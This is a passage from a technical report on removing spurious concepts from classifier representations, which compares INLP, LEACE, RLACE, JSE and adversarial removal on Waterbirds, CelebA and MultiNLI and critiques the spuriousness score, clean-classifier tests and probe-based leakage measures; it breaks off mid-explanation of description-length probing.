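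Holstege and colleagues' results at zero correlation, where there is no shortcut to learn, can show whether some groups are harder to classify than others. In Waterbirds, the standard classifier's accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.7% in all four groups and 90.1% for landbirds on land, so camouflage cannot explain why LEACE left that group at 61.1%. In CelebA, the groups did differ in difficulty, but the two that become majority groups in the correlated training sets were the easier ones. In MultiNLI, adding "!!" changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point for either label.

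### Reading the four combinations of rise and fall

A simple model makes the inference more exact. Suppose the classifier gives each picture a score, and the answer is correct when the score is positive. Within a group, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The task features contribute *t* to the mean score. The background adds *b* when it is the usual one for that bird, and subtracts *b* when it is not. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, then

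accuracy on the usual background = Φ(*t* + *b*)

accuracy on the unusual background = Φ(*t* − *b*)

With groups of equal size, average accuracy is the mean of these two values and worst-group accuracy is Φ(*t* − |*b*|). If *t* is positive, both rise as *t* grows and fall as *b* moves away from zero in either direction. For example, with *t* = 1.3 and *b* = 0, every group is 90.3% accurate. If *b* increases to 0.6, average accuracy falls to 86.5% and worst-group accuracy to 75.8%. The average falls because the group that was helped had few errors left to correct, so it gains less accuracy than the other group loses.

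In this model, a fall in both accuracies means that *t* has shrunk, *b* has grown in magnitude, or both. If *b* is negative, the classifier treats water as evidence for a landbird. This also uses the background, as the original shortcut did, and it is the "new way" of relying on the concept that the argument allows for.

| Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Interpretation on an uncorrelated test set |
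|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The classifier relies less on the concept and has kept most of its task features, but it may still use the concept. |
| Falls | Rises | The classifier relies less on the concept but has lost task features. |
| Rises | Falls | Large groups have gained at the expense of a small one. |
| Falls | Falls | The classifier has lost task features, relies more strongly on the concept or in the opposite direction, or both. |

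The third combination, in which average accuracy rises and worst-group accuracy falls, is rare and often has little to do with the concept. For example, a classifier might be right on 85% of every group in a test set with 78% landbirds. If refitting makes it predict "landbird" more often, its accuracy might become 90% for landbirds and 75% for waterbirds. Average accuracy would then rise to 86.7%, while worst-group accuracy would fall by ten points.

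The first row does not establish that a method has succeeded. The premises imply that success raises worst-group accuracy and does not lower average accuracy, but a method can produce the same changes without succeeding. For example, if *b* goes from 0.9 to −0.4 and *t* stays the same, both accuracies rise, but the classifier still uses the concept.

### Results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

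The table shows results, in percent, from Holstege and colleagues' 2024 comparison. They used a training correlation of 0.9 and uncorrelated test sets. Each value is a mean over five runs, with its standard error in brackets. They report no result for adversarial removal on MultiNLI.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
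|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.4 (0.6) | 86.7 (0.5) | 55.3 (2.2) | 78.9 (0.7) | 49.7 (2.2) | 74.3 (0.7) |
| Adversarial | 70.2 (1.7) | 84.5 (0.7) | 57.0 (2.1) | 79.6 (1.1) | – | – |
| INLP | 71.8 (1.5) | 82.0 (0.7) | 57.4 (1.3) | 73.0 (0.5) | 48.1 (3.1) | 55.0 (2.1) |
| LEACE | 61.1 (1.1) | 78.5 (0.5) | 59.6 (0.9) | 73.5 (0.5) | 67.6 (1.1) | 79.8 (0.3) |
| RLACE | 57.4 (1.1) | 77.5 (0.4) | 57.2 (1.0) | 73.4 (0.6) | 61.2 (1.2) | 78.3 (0.4) |
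| JSE | 87.8 (0.4) | 90.4 (0.4) | 74.4 (1.5) | 84.9 (0.5) | 63.4 (1.3) | 79.9 (0.3) |

LEACE fails on Waterbirds, where it lowers both average and worst-group accuracy. On CelebA it raises worst-group accuracy but lowers the average. On MultiNLI it raises both, and its worst-group accuracy is the highest of any method tested. Lowering both accuracies therefore counts as a failure only on the dataset where it happens. JSE raises both accuracies on all three datasets, but it was proposed in the same paper that reports these results. Researchers have since compared newer methods, including SPLICE in 2025 and others in 2026, so this ranking describes the field as of 2024.

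Some of these falls are small enough to be chance. If the runs for two methods are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

With INLP, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.6 points on Waterbirds (standard error 1.6) and by 1.6 points on MultiNLI (standard error 3.8). Both falls are smaller than their standard errors, so neither is good evidence that INLP lowers worst-group accuracy. Even harmless edits can lower accuracy slightly. On the toy data without correlation, where there is no shortcut to remove, INLP scored 0.18 points below the standard classifier in the worst group and 0.04 points below it on average.

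INLP's losses in average accuracy are much larger than their standard errors. It lost 4.7 points on Waterbirds, with a standard error of 0.8, and 19.3 points on MultiNLI, with a standard error of 2.2. It is safer to say that INLP lowered average accuracy and did not improve worst-group accuracy than to say that it lowered both. INLP still failed, because the third premise requires a gain.

On Waterbirds, LEACE lowers worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points and average accuracy by 8.2, with standard errors of 1.2 and 0.7. The drops also grow steadily with the training correlation. They are 2.6 and 1.1 points at a correlation of 0.7, and 8.0 and 4.6 points at 0.8. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

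The gain on CelebA is less certain. At a training correlation of 0.9, LEACE raised worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points, with a standard error of 2.3. At 0.7, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.0 points and average accuracy by 3.1. The loss became a gain because, as the correlation grew, LEACE's worst-group accuracy fell from 72.9% to 59.6%, while the standard classifier's fell further, from 76.0% to 55.3%.

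### Lost task features or new reliance on the concept

The two accuracies alone cannot distinguish the possible causes of a fall, but the accuracies of the four groups can help. In the model above, each pair of groups with the same task label gives an estimate of *t* and *b*:

*t* = ½ [Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the usual background) + Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the unusual background)]

*b* = ½ [Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the usual background) − Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the unusual background)]

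The next table shows the results of applying these formulas to the group accuracies at a correlation of 0.9, averaged over the two task labels. "Background" means sex for CelebA and punctuation for MultiNLI.

| Method | Waterbirds, *t* | Waterbirds, *b* | CelebA, *t* | CelebA, *b* | MultiNLI, *t* | MultiNLI, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.23 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
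| Adversarial | 1.19 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.70 | – | – |
| INLP | 1.03 | −0.33 | 0.68 | −0.45 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| LEACE | 1.03 | −0.49 | 0.68 | −0.39 | 0.91 | −0.43 |
| RLACE | 1.03 | −0.59 | 0.70 | −0.48 | 0.88 | −0.49 |
| JSE | 1.28 | 0.02 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

These estimates are rough because the scores may not follow a normal distribution and the accuracies are averages over runs. Differences of a few hundredths are meaningless, but large ones are informative.

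On Waterbirds, INLP, LEACE and RLACE all reduced *t* by about the same amount, so they seem to have lost similar amounts of information about the bird. They differ in how far they overshot with the background. RLACE reversed the shortcut to slightly more than its original strength and has the lowest accuracy. Adversarial removal also lowered both accuracies on Waterbirds, but for a different reason. It left the shortcut as strong as before, which agrees with Holstege and colleagues' view that the spurious features survived the training.

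They too noticed that after INLP, LEACE and RLACE, the classifier did much worse on combinations that were common in training, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. They suspect that the removal mixed bird and background features, which Kumar and colleagues had proved possible for INLP. They also made heat maps of the image regions that influence the classifier's answer. In one, the water contributed to the classifier mistaking a waterbird for a landbird after INLP.

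On MultiNLI, INLP eliminated the influence of "!!" almost entirely, but it also removed nearly all the task information, so the resulting classifier is hardly better than guessing. INLP still did better than any other method on the first half of the definition of success.

On MultiNLI, LEACE kept the task information but reversed the shortcut. Both its accuracies rose because the reversed shortcut is only about half as strong as the original. JSE reached the same average accuracy by leaving about half of the original shortcut in place, so both classifiers still use "!!". On Waterbirds, the original shortcut was weaker, so a reversal of similar size brought no benefit to offset the lost task features.

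A classifier with a reversed shortcut can still beat the standard one on some test sets. On Waterbirds, the group accuracies imply that the LEACE classifier is more accurate when fewer than about a third of the test pictures have the usual background. It would be odd to call this successful removal, since the classifier's advantage comes from using the background.

### Losses that a user may accept

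Someone who removes a concept for privacy or fairness may reject the first premise and accept lower accuracy. The two accuracies then measure how much the removal reduces performance, and other tests are needed to establish whether it achieved its aim.

In an example from Khani and Liang, the main task is to recognise toxic online comments. They chose 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", as the spurious feature and replaced them all with the same placeholder. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest difference between terms in the share of toxic comments that the classifier recognised fell from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points. For non-toxic comments, the largest difference fell from 20.5 to 1.8 points.

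Many people would accept a one-point loss for that. Part of the loss may only reflect biased labels in the data. Khani and Liang found some, including a toxic label for the comment "username is gay", and a classifier that correctly calls such a comment non-toxic is scored as wrong. However, while accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments containing "gay", it fell by 40 points on toxic ones, so the new classifier misses more abuse.

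In fairness research, "levelling down" means achieving equality by making people worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term for methods that make every group worse off or bring better-performing groups down to the level of the worst.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts the risk of lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can first reclassify uncertain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms, the developers can close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps nobody.

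Developers can end up with a method that lowers both accuracies because equality between groups does not determine how good a classifier has to be. A common fairness measure is the difference between two groups in the share of positive cases that the classifier recognises. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a difference of zero, so it counts as perfectly fair by this measure. The difference alone also doesn't show whether the two shares became equal at a higher or a lower level.

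In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties for unequal error rates. On average over 13 attributes, these methods made the groups more equal by lowering accuracy for both sexes, with the larger loss in the group that had been better off. Only their own method, which generates additional varied training pictures, raised accuracy in the worse-off group.

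Their explanation is that large networks fit the training pictures almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any difference between groups on those pictures for a fairness method to correct. The differences on new pictures come from how well the network generalises. A method that ignores held-out data has no reliable way to improve generalisation for the worse-off group, but it can easily make the network worse for everyone. Their analysis covers only fairness measures that a perfect classifier would satisfy.

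INLP's result on MultiNLI is close to this kind of levelling down. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 45 points with the standard classifier to under 8 points after INLP, mainly because accuracy in the two majority groups fell from over 96% to about 55%. Neither minority group's accuracy changed by more than chance could explain, so the gap alone would give a misleading impression of great improvement. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging fairness by accuracy in the worst group, which a method cannot raise merely by lowering accuracy in the others.

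LEACE on Waterbirds is different because two groups gained. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 91.1% for landbirds on water and from 72.9% to 95.4% for waterbirds on land, so this is not levelling down in the sense of making every group worse off. Someone especially interested in those groups could reasonably prefer the edited classifier, but their case would be weak when JSE was available, since JSE brought both groups to nearly 90% and kept the others at about the same level.

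Fairness is also a limited defence of such a method. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do not help the disadvantaged group, and conclude that this "levelling down" can rarely be justified in practice. They propose that developers set a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the minimum were 70% accuracy, the standard Waterbirds classifier would meet it at a training correlation of 0.9, but the classifiers edited with LEACE and RLACE would not.

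## The spuriousness score and the clean-classifier test

Low accuracy in one group does not prove that a classifier uses the concept, because that group may be harder to classify. Kumar and colleagues therefore use as a baseline the accuracy of a clean classifier, which is the same kind of main-task classifier but does not use the concept. They compare other classifiers with it to calculate a "spuriousness score". They also apply removal methods to the clean classifier, which the methods should leave unchanged.

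### How the score works

The score pools the minority groups, where the training correlation fails. If *a*(*f*) is the accuracy of a classifier *f* on all minority examples together, and *a*(clean) is the clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples, then

spuriousness score of *f* = | 1 − *a*(*f*) / *a*(clean) |

A score of 0 means that the two classifiers are equally accurate on the minority examples. If the clean classifier is right on 90% of them and the other classifier on 72%, the other classifier scores 0.2, because 72% is a fifth lower than 90%.

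Like worst-group accuracy, the score relies on a classifier that follows the correlation making mistakes where the correlation doesn't hold. Dividing by the clean accuracy adjusts for difficulty. If the minority pictures happen to be blurry, the clean classifier misclassifies more of them too, and the score stays near 0.

The definition assumes that the task and concept labels are both binary, and it requires only those labels and a clean classifier. Kumar and colleagues wanted such a measure because their theorems refer to features derived from the concept, which nobody can identify in a real network. The score also measures whether the classifier uses the concept, whereas leakage only shows whether a probe can find it.

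### What a clean classifier assumes

To train a clean classifier, Kumar and colleagues keep only the examples with one value of the concept, because a concept that never varies cannot help predict the label. For MultiNLI, where their concept is negation, they use sentence pairs without negation words. In Twitter-PAN16, the main task is to tell whether a tweet mentions another user, the concept is the author's gender, and the clean classifier is trained only on tweets by women. In Twitter-AAE, the main task is to tell positive from negative tweets, the concept is the author's race, and the clean classifier is trained only on tweets labelled as written by white authors.

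This does not guarantee that the classifier performs well on the other value of the concept. Half of the minority groups contain a value absent from its training data, such as negation words, and it may do badly on them for that reason alone. Its lower accuracy would then make other classifiers look better than they are. If unfamiliarity lowers the clean accuracy from 90% to 85%, a classifier with 80% accuracy gets a spuriousness score of 0.06 instead of 0.11.

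The selection can also leave too little data. In the original Waterbirds training set, the pictures with a land background show about 3,500 landbirds but only 56 waterbirds. A classifier trained on these alone might recognise waterbirds poorly, and its accuracy would then be a bad baseline.

The method also assumes that the concept is irrelevant to the task, which is not fully true of negation. A classifier that has learned what negation means could be more accurate than the clean classifier on minority examples, and it would then get a positive spuriousness score because the formula takes an absolute value.

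In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues instead trained the clean classifier on data with both concept values and no correlation between concept and label. They could not have calculated the score on a dataset with a single concept value, because it has no majority and minority groups. Uncorrelated data remove the simple shortcut, but a classifier may still use the concept in combination with other features, as in the integer-sequence task of Joshi and colleagues.

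### Checking the score by changing the input

A more direct way to test whether a classifier uses a concept is to change the concept in the input and see how the prediction changes. Kumar and colleagues built an artificial dataset, Synthetic-Text, that makes this easy. Each of its 1,000 sentences contains ten random words. The main task is to tell sentences made of number words, such as "fifteen", from sentences made of other words, such as "balloon". The concept is length, which they increased by adding the word "pad" ten times. They could add or delete the padding, leave the other words alone, and measure the change in predicted probability, which they call ΔProb. This measure requires neither groups nor a clean classifier.

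For classifiers trained with adversarial removal, the correlation between the spuriousness score and ΔProb was 0.83 with 10% of the task and concept labels flipped at random, and 0.95 with 30% flipped. Without flipped labels, both measures were zero at every training correlation.

These correlations appear to rest on only six points each, since Kumar and colleagues used six training correlations in their experiments and the reported p-values, 0.040 and 0.003, are about what one would expect from six points. With so few points, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.98. All the points come from one removal method and one dataset. The result supports the score as a rough indicator of how much an adversarially trained classifier uses a concept, but it doesn't show whether the score works for classifiers edited with INLP or LEACE, which can use the concept in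 the opposite direction.

Kumar and colleagues did not calculate ΔProb for their real datasets because changing a concept such as an author's gender in the text is difficult. It would be feasible for some benchmarks, because an experimenter can delete "!!" from a MultiNLI sentence or put the same Waterbirds bird in front of a different landscape, since those pictures are composites.

### Scores for adversarial removal

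Kumar and colleagues then used the score to compare adversarial removal with standard training at several training correlations. They plotted the results as curves without giving exact values. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the score at every correlation but left it well above zero. On Twitter-PAN16 and Twitter-AAE, it did not reduce the score significantly. On Synthetic-Text with flipped labels, the standard classifier scored zero and adversarial removal raised the score, so the method made the classifier rely on sentence length.

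Poor tuning is unlikely to explain why the score stayed above zero after adversarial removal. The researchers tried adversary strengths from 0.00001 to 2 and chose the one that lowered the score most without harming main-task accuracy. No strength brought the score to zero. In another experiment, on Synthetic-Text, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced ΔProb after adversarial removal.

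### Applying removal to a clean classifier

A removal method should leave a clean classifier's predictions unchanged, whereas nobody knows exactly what it should change in an ordinary classifier. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing on a clean classifier as a basic check, because no reasonable method should turn it into one that uses the concept.

With a linear method, it is easy to see what the test detects. Suppose the final layer has weights *w*, and the method projects out a direction *v* of length one. The classifier's output for a representation *z* then changes from *w*ᵀ*z* to

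*w*ᵀ*z* − (*w*ᵀ*v*)(*v*ᵀ*z*)

If *v* contains only the concept, the clean classifier puts no weight on it, so *w*ᵀ*v* is zero and the output stays the same. If the output changes, *v* must contain something that the clean classifier uses. For example, in the two-number representation from the beginning, with the bird first and the background second, a clean final layer has weights (1, 0). Projecting out (0, 1) leaves the weights unchanged. Projecting out a slanted direction, (0.6, 0.8), effectively changes them to (0.64, −0.48), so the classifier now uses the background.

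Kumar and colleagues trained clean classifiers, froze the encoder and the final layer, and ran up to 20 rounds of INLP. They used the language model RoBERTa as the encoder for MultiNLI and the Twitter datasets, and a sum of pre-trained word vectors for Synthetic-Text. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every correlation above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%. On Synthetic-Text, it reached 50% at every correlation, and faster at higher correlations.

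The MultiNLI results help explain this. At a correlation of 0.5, a probe trained on the clean representation predicted negation no better than chance, and INLP did not ruin the classifier. At higher correlations, the probe's accuracy rose with the correlation, although the representation was the same. The probe was evidently predicting negation from the features that distinguish contradictions, and INLP then removed those features.

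Besides lowering accuracy, INLP could make a classifier rely more on the concept it was meant to remove. On Synthetic-Text at a correlation of 0.8, the original classifier ignored sentence length. By the seventh round, when accuracy first dropped, changing the length of a sentence moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Stopping INLP at the first drop in accuracy would therefore have been too late to prevent this.

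The frozen final layer, whose weights no longer suit the edited vectors, does not fully explain the damage. When Kumar and colleagues refitted this layer after every round, the damage was smaller, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% at correlations above 0.8 on Synthetic-Text, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE.

They also started adversarial removal from clean classifiers, and the spuriousness score rose on both Synthetic-Text and MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, the rise may come from ordinary training rather than the adversary, because adversarial removal continues to train the network on the main task with correlated data, and standard training on such data leads to an even higher score. On Synthetic-Text, the adversary is the more likely cause, because standard training left the score at zero.

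Holstege and colleagues repeated the test with BERT and a more clearly spurious concept, the two exclamation marks ("!!"). They trained a clean BERT classifier on MultiNLI pairs without "!!", fitted the removal methods to data with and without it, and measured average and worst-group accuracy on an uncorrelated test set. Only JSE, their own method, did not reduce accuracy. The other methods reduced it more as the correlation in the data used for removal increased, as INLP had in the earlier experiments.

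JSE has an advantage in this test because it removes only directions that predict the concept better than the task. In a clean representation, the task features should predict the task better, so JSE should leave them alone. Holstege and colleagues take the result as a sign that JSE removed the concept's features and kept those of the main task. Unchanged accuracy supports only the second claim, since a method that removed nothing would do equally well. The test can therefore reveal that a method damages task features, but passing it is not enough to show that removal works. In the ordinary MultiNLI experiment at a correlation of 0.9, for example, JSE left about half of the original shortcut in place.

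### The challenge to amnesic probing

The clean-classifier test poses a problem for researchers who remove concepts to find out what a network uses. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, the experimenter removes a concept from a trained network's representation with INLP and measures main-task accuracy. If accuracy falls, the experimenter concludes that the network was using the concept.

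The clean classifiers of Kumar and colleagues did not use the concept, but their accuracy still fell after INLP, so amnesic probing would lead to the wrong conclusion that they did use it. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing is flawed because it depends on a good concept classifier, and training a probe on correlated data does not produce one.

Removing random directions would not be an adequate control, because a few random directions rarely coincide with the task features, whereas a probe's directions tend to include them whenever task and concept are correlated. A clean classifier would be a better control, and only accuracy lost beyond the clean classifier's own loss would count as evidence. But after enough rounds of removal on MultiNLI, the clean classifier is already at chance, so no further loss is possible. The inference is safer when task and concept are uncorrelated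 in the removal data, because INLP then did much less harm to the clean classifiers on the real datasets.

### A hard case for the score

Holstege and colleagues' Waterbirds results show that a method can get a good spuriousness score while doing a lot of damage. Their paper does not report the score, so the values below were calculated for this report from the paper's group accuracies. The paper also has no Waterbirds classifier trained on a single background, so the standard classifier trained at a correlation of 0.5 is used in place of the clean one.

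The reference classifier's minority-group accuracies are 88.85% for landbirds on water and 91.71% for waterbirds on land, with a mean of 90.28%. At a training correlation of 0.9, the standard classifier's mean is 75.20% and LEACE's is 93.28%. The scores are

standard: | 1 − 75.20 / 90.28 | ≈ 0.17

LEACE: | 1 − 93.28 / 90.28 | ≈ 0.03

By this measure, LEACE removed most of the problem. Yet it lowered worst-group accuracy by about 11 points. (The definition pools the minority examples, so the larger group should count for more. With 78% landbirds, the scores are about 0.15 and 0.03, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

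The same calculation gives the following results for the other methods, with accuracies in percent. Each value in the minority and majority columns is the unweighted mean of two groups' accuracies.

| Classifier | Minority groups | Spuriousness score | Majority groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (correlation 0.5) | 90.3 | 0 | 89.6 | 87.3 |
| Standard | 75.2 | 0.17 | 95.2 | 72.4 |
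| Adversarial | 73.8 | 0.18 | 95.5 | 70.2 |
| INLP | 91.3 | 0.01 | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| LEACE | 93.3 | 0.03 | 69.8 | 61.1 |
| RLACE | 94.5 | 0.05 | 66.4 | 57.4 |
| JSE | 89.6 | 0.01 | 90.3 | 87.8 |

The spuriousness score works as intended for adversarial removal. It is about the same as for the standard classifier, which agrees with the Twitter results. The scores are also close on CelebA, at 0.24 for adversarial removal and 0.25 for standard training. But on Waterbirds, INLP and JSE have nearly the same score, even though INLP's worst-group accuracy is 16 points lower.

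The formula omits majority-group accuracy, which is the accuracy that INLP, LEACE and RLACE reduced. LEACE's mean accuracy in the majority groups is almost 20 points below the reference. Because these methods reversed the shortcut, their worst group is now a majority group, whose accuracy does not affect the score.

The absolute value adds to the problem because it treats a classifier that does slightly better than the reference on minority examples like one that does slightly worse, although doing better can be a sign of a reversed shortcut. The score also penalises the two directions very unequally, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With a reference of 90.28%, the highest possible score for doing too well is 0.11. A classifier that always associated water with landbirds and land with waterbirds would get every minority picture right and every majority picture wrong, and it would score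 0.11, while one that always followed the original correlation would score 1.

INLP scores 0.01 because two faults nearly cancel. In the model used earlier for the four groups, accuracy in a minority group is Φ(*t* − *b*), where *t* is the contribution of the task features and *b* that of the background. The reference classifier has *t* ≈ 1.28 and *b* ≈ −0.02, a difference of 1.30. INLP reduced *t* to 1.03, which lowers minority accuracy, and changed *b* to −0.33, which raises it. The difference is now 1.36, so minority accuracy is almost the same as for the reference. A classifier that has lost task features and reversed the shortcut can therefore get almost the same score as one that has done neither.

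The spuriousness score can also be high when a classifier hardly uses the concept. On MultiNLI at a correlation of 0.9, INLP removed almost all of the influence of "!!" but destroyed most of the task information. INLP's score is 0.36, again using the standard classifier at a correlation of 0.5 as the reference. The standard classifier at 0.9, which relies heavily on "!!", scores 0.39. INLP's score reflects lost task features, even though the name "spuriousness score" suggests reliance on the concept.

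Most of this ambiguity disappears if one drops the absolute value and makes the same comparison for the majority groups:

relative change = *a*(*f*) / *a*(reference) − 1

On Waterbirds, the standard classifier's relative change is −0.17 in the minority groups and +0.06 in the majority groups, the pattern of an ordinary shortcut. LEACE's changes are +0.03 and −0.22, the pattern of a reversed shortcut combined with lost task features. JSE's are −0.01 and +0.01. On MultiNLI, the standard classifier's changes are −0.39 and +0.14, while INLP's are −0.36 and −0.34. INLP's losses are nearly equal, as one would expect if it had destroyed task features and left little reliance on "!!".

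## Measuring whether the concept is gone

A more direct approach is to train a new probe to predict the concept from the edited vectors, then test it on vectors it has not seen. Leakage is the probe's performance on this test. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained probes to recover gender from the Bias in Bios biographies. The probes were right 99.4% of the time before removal and between 54.1% and 58.8% afterwards, depending on the removal method. Guessing without the biography is right 53.5% of the time.

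### What linear guardedness guarantees

A single probe can miss what another would find, as happened with adversarial removal. Linear guardedness rules this out for linear probes. If *z* is the representation and *c* the concept label, *z* linearly guards *c* when every linear probe, with weights *W* and offset *b*, satisfies

average loss of (*b* + *Wz*) ≥ lowest average loss of any constant guess

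for every convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, is convex.

As the first section mentioned, this is equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the concept label. *LEACE* proves it by way of the average vectors. With a convex loss, spreading a class's scores around their mean can only raise that class's average loss. A linear probe therefore does no better than it would if every picture had the average vector of its class. If water and land pictures have the same average vector, the probe can only make a constant guess. If the averages differ, a probe can beat the constant guess on cross-entropy by putting a little weight on the difference. The link to covariance is the identity

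Cov(*z*ᵢ, *c*) = P(*c* = 1) × (mean of *z*ᵢ when *c* = 1 − overall mean of *z*ᵢ)

which is zero exactly when the two means agree.

The strongest argument for this measure is that it covers linear classifiers nobody has trained yet. A final layer is linear, so if someone later refits one for any task, its average score will be the same for water and land pictures. *LEACE* makes the more general point that a network's output cannot contain more information about a concept than the representation it comes from, so if the concept is truly absent, no later layer can use it. Someone who publishes representations for others to use needs this assurance, which main-task accuracy cannot provide because it measures only one classifier.

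The guarantee is narrower than it sounds, as a small example shows. Suppose each picture has two numbers, one for the bird (+1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). Each value is equally common, and bird and background match in 80% of pictures. LEACE then changes the vector (bird, background) to

(bird − 0.6 × background, 0)

| Group | Share of pictures | First number after LEACE |
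|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 40% | 0.4 |
| Waterbird on land | 10% | 1.6 |
| Landbird on water | 10% | −1.6 |
| Landbird on land | 40% | −0.4 |

The average for water pictures is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and the average for land pictures is also 0. The vectors are therefore linearly guarded, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy will give every picture a 50% chance of water. But each group has its own value, so a nonlinear probe could identify the background every time. Even a single threshold does better than chance, since answering "land" above 1 and "water" below it is right for 60% of the pictures. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not based on a convex loss.

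The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit LEACE. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear probe trained and tested on those data scores exactly at chance by construction, so the result says nothing about new data. They measure leakage by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. For a representation of *d* numbers, *n* fitting examples and a share *p* of examples with the concept, they estimate that sampling error could let a linear probe reach about

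Φ( √( (*d* − 1) / (2*n* *p*(1 − *p*)) ) )

on new data. With 768 numbers and *p* = 0.5, this is 0.65 for 10,000 examples and 0.55 for 100,000. They treat the formula as a rough upper value, since a real probe has to find the leftover direction from limited data of its own.

### What intact task features reveal about the concept

A probe above chance does not prove that removal failed. If bird and background match in a share *r* of the pictures, a probe can recognise the bird and answer with its usual background. If it recognises the bird with accuracy *q*, whatever the background, its accuracy for the background is

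*q* *r* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.8, this accuracy is 80% if the bird features are perfect and 74% if *q* = 0.9. In the original Waterbirds training set, naming each bird's usual background is right 95% of the time, while always answering "land" is right 74% of the time. When the task features are intact, leakage should be at least as high as the accuracy of naming the usual background, so a linear probe at chance on correlated data is a warning sign. In the example above, LEACE reached chance by mixing the background into the bird number with the opposite sign, which cancelled the correlation.

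He and colleagues give the corresponding value for AUROC. If β is the share of waterbirds among water pictures minus their share among land pictures, the bird label alone predicts the background with an AUROC of

½ + |β| / 2

They call this the "imputation ceiling", because no probe can exceed it unless the representation contains information about the concept beyond what the task label implies. When the concept and task label match in 80% of examples, β is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. Accuracy above the ceiling shows that the extra information is present. Accuracy below it doesn't rule that out, since the probe may only have failed to separate the extra information from what the task label implies.

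If bird type and background are uncorrelated in the probing set, the probe accuracy expected after the background has been removed drops to chance. From 1,000 pictures with an 80% match, the experimenter can keep all 200 mismatched pictures and 200 of the 800 matched ones, with both birds equally common in each group. The bird type then doesn't predict the background, so a probe that clearly beats 50% must be using background features. Both the probe's training set and its test set need to be balanced this way. A probe trained on correlated pictures may learn to rely on bird features, and would then score at chance on the uncorrelated test set even if the background were still fully present.

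Balancing the data can also reveal leakage that LEACE appeared to have removed. In the example, once bird and background are uncorrelated, the first number averages −0.6 for water and +0.6 for land, so a linear probe can use it to separate the two. The negative sign matches the reversed shortcut that LEACE left on Waterbirds.

With toy data, the experimenter knows the true features and can check for them directly. They fit a linear regression from the edited vector to each original feature, instead of predicting the concept label, and report the share of that feature's variance that the regression explains. The example above gives these results.

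| Pictures used for the regression | Background explained | Bird explained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% match | 0% | 64% |
| Uncorrelated | 26% | 74% |

Deleting only the background number would leave the bird 100% explained in both rows. The background would be 0% explained on uncorrelated pictures but 36% explained at an 80% match, because the bird then predicts the background. Reconstruction therefore reveals both faults of the edit, but the linear version detects the remaining background only on uncorrelated pictures.

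Real networks offer no such ground truth. As a partial substitute, *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) splits a language model's representation into a concept part and a remainder, and estimates how much information each part contains. Its erasure ratio is

1 − (information about the concept in the remainder) / (information about the concept in the whole)

A value of 1 means complete erasure. LEACE did not reach 1, so the remainder still contained some information about the concept. A second ratio measures how much other information the remainder kept. It averaged 0.83, so the edit also removed some information unrelated to the concept.

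### Nonlinear probes and description length

The difference between linear and nonlinear leakage can be large. When He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of CelebA faces from four image networks, they trained probes on new pictures. Averaged over 85 pairs of attributes, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the network, but small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. The nonlinear leakage may not matter if the edited vectors go straight to a linear final layer, but it does if more nonlinear layers follow or if other people can train whatever probe they like.

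But stronger removal can give worse results. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested methods that also target quadratic information (squares and products of the numbers). All of them backfired in some way, while LEACE reliably made features harder to learn.

Nonlinear probes raise another problem, because a large enough probe can memorise labels that the representation hardly encodes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a probe to predict words' parts of speech from the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, and it was right for 93.7% of the words. In a control task, each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The same kind of probe reached 96.3% on this task, so judged by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to encode random labels better than parts of speech.

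Description length measures how much effort the probe needs as well as how well it does. Suppose a sender knows all the labels and a receiver has only the representations. The description length is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover the labels. In the online version, the sender transmits them in blocks. The first block has *t*₁ labels with *K* possible values and gets no help from a probe. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to compress the next block:

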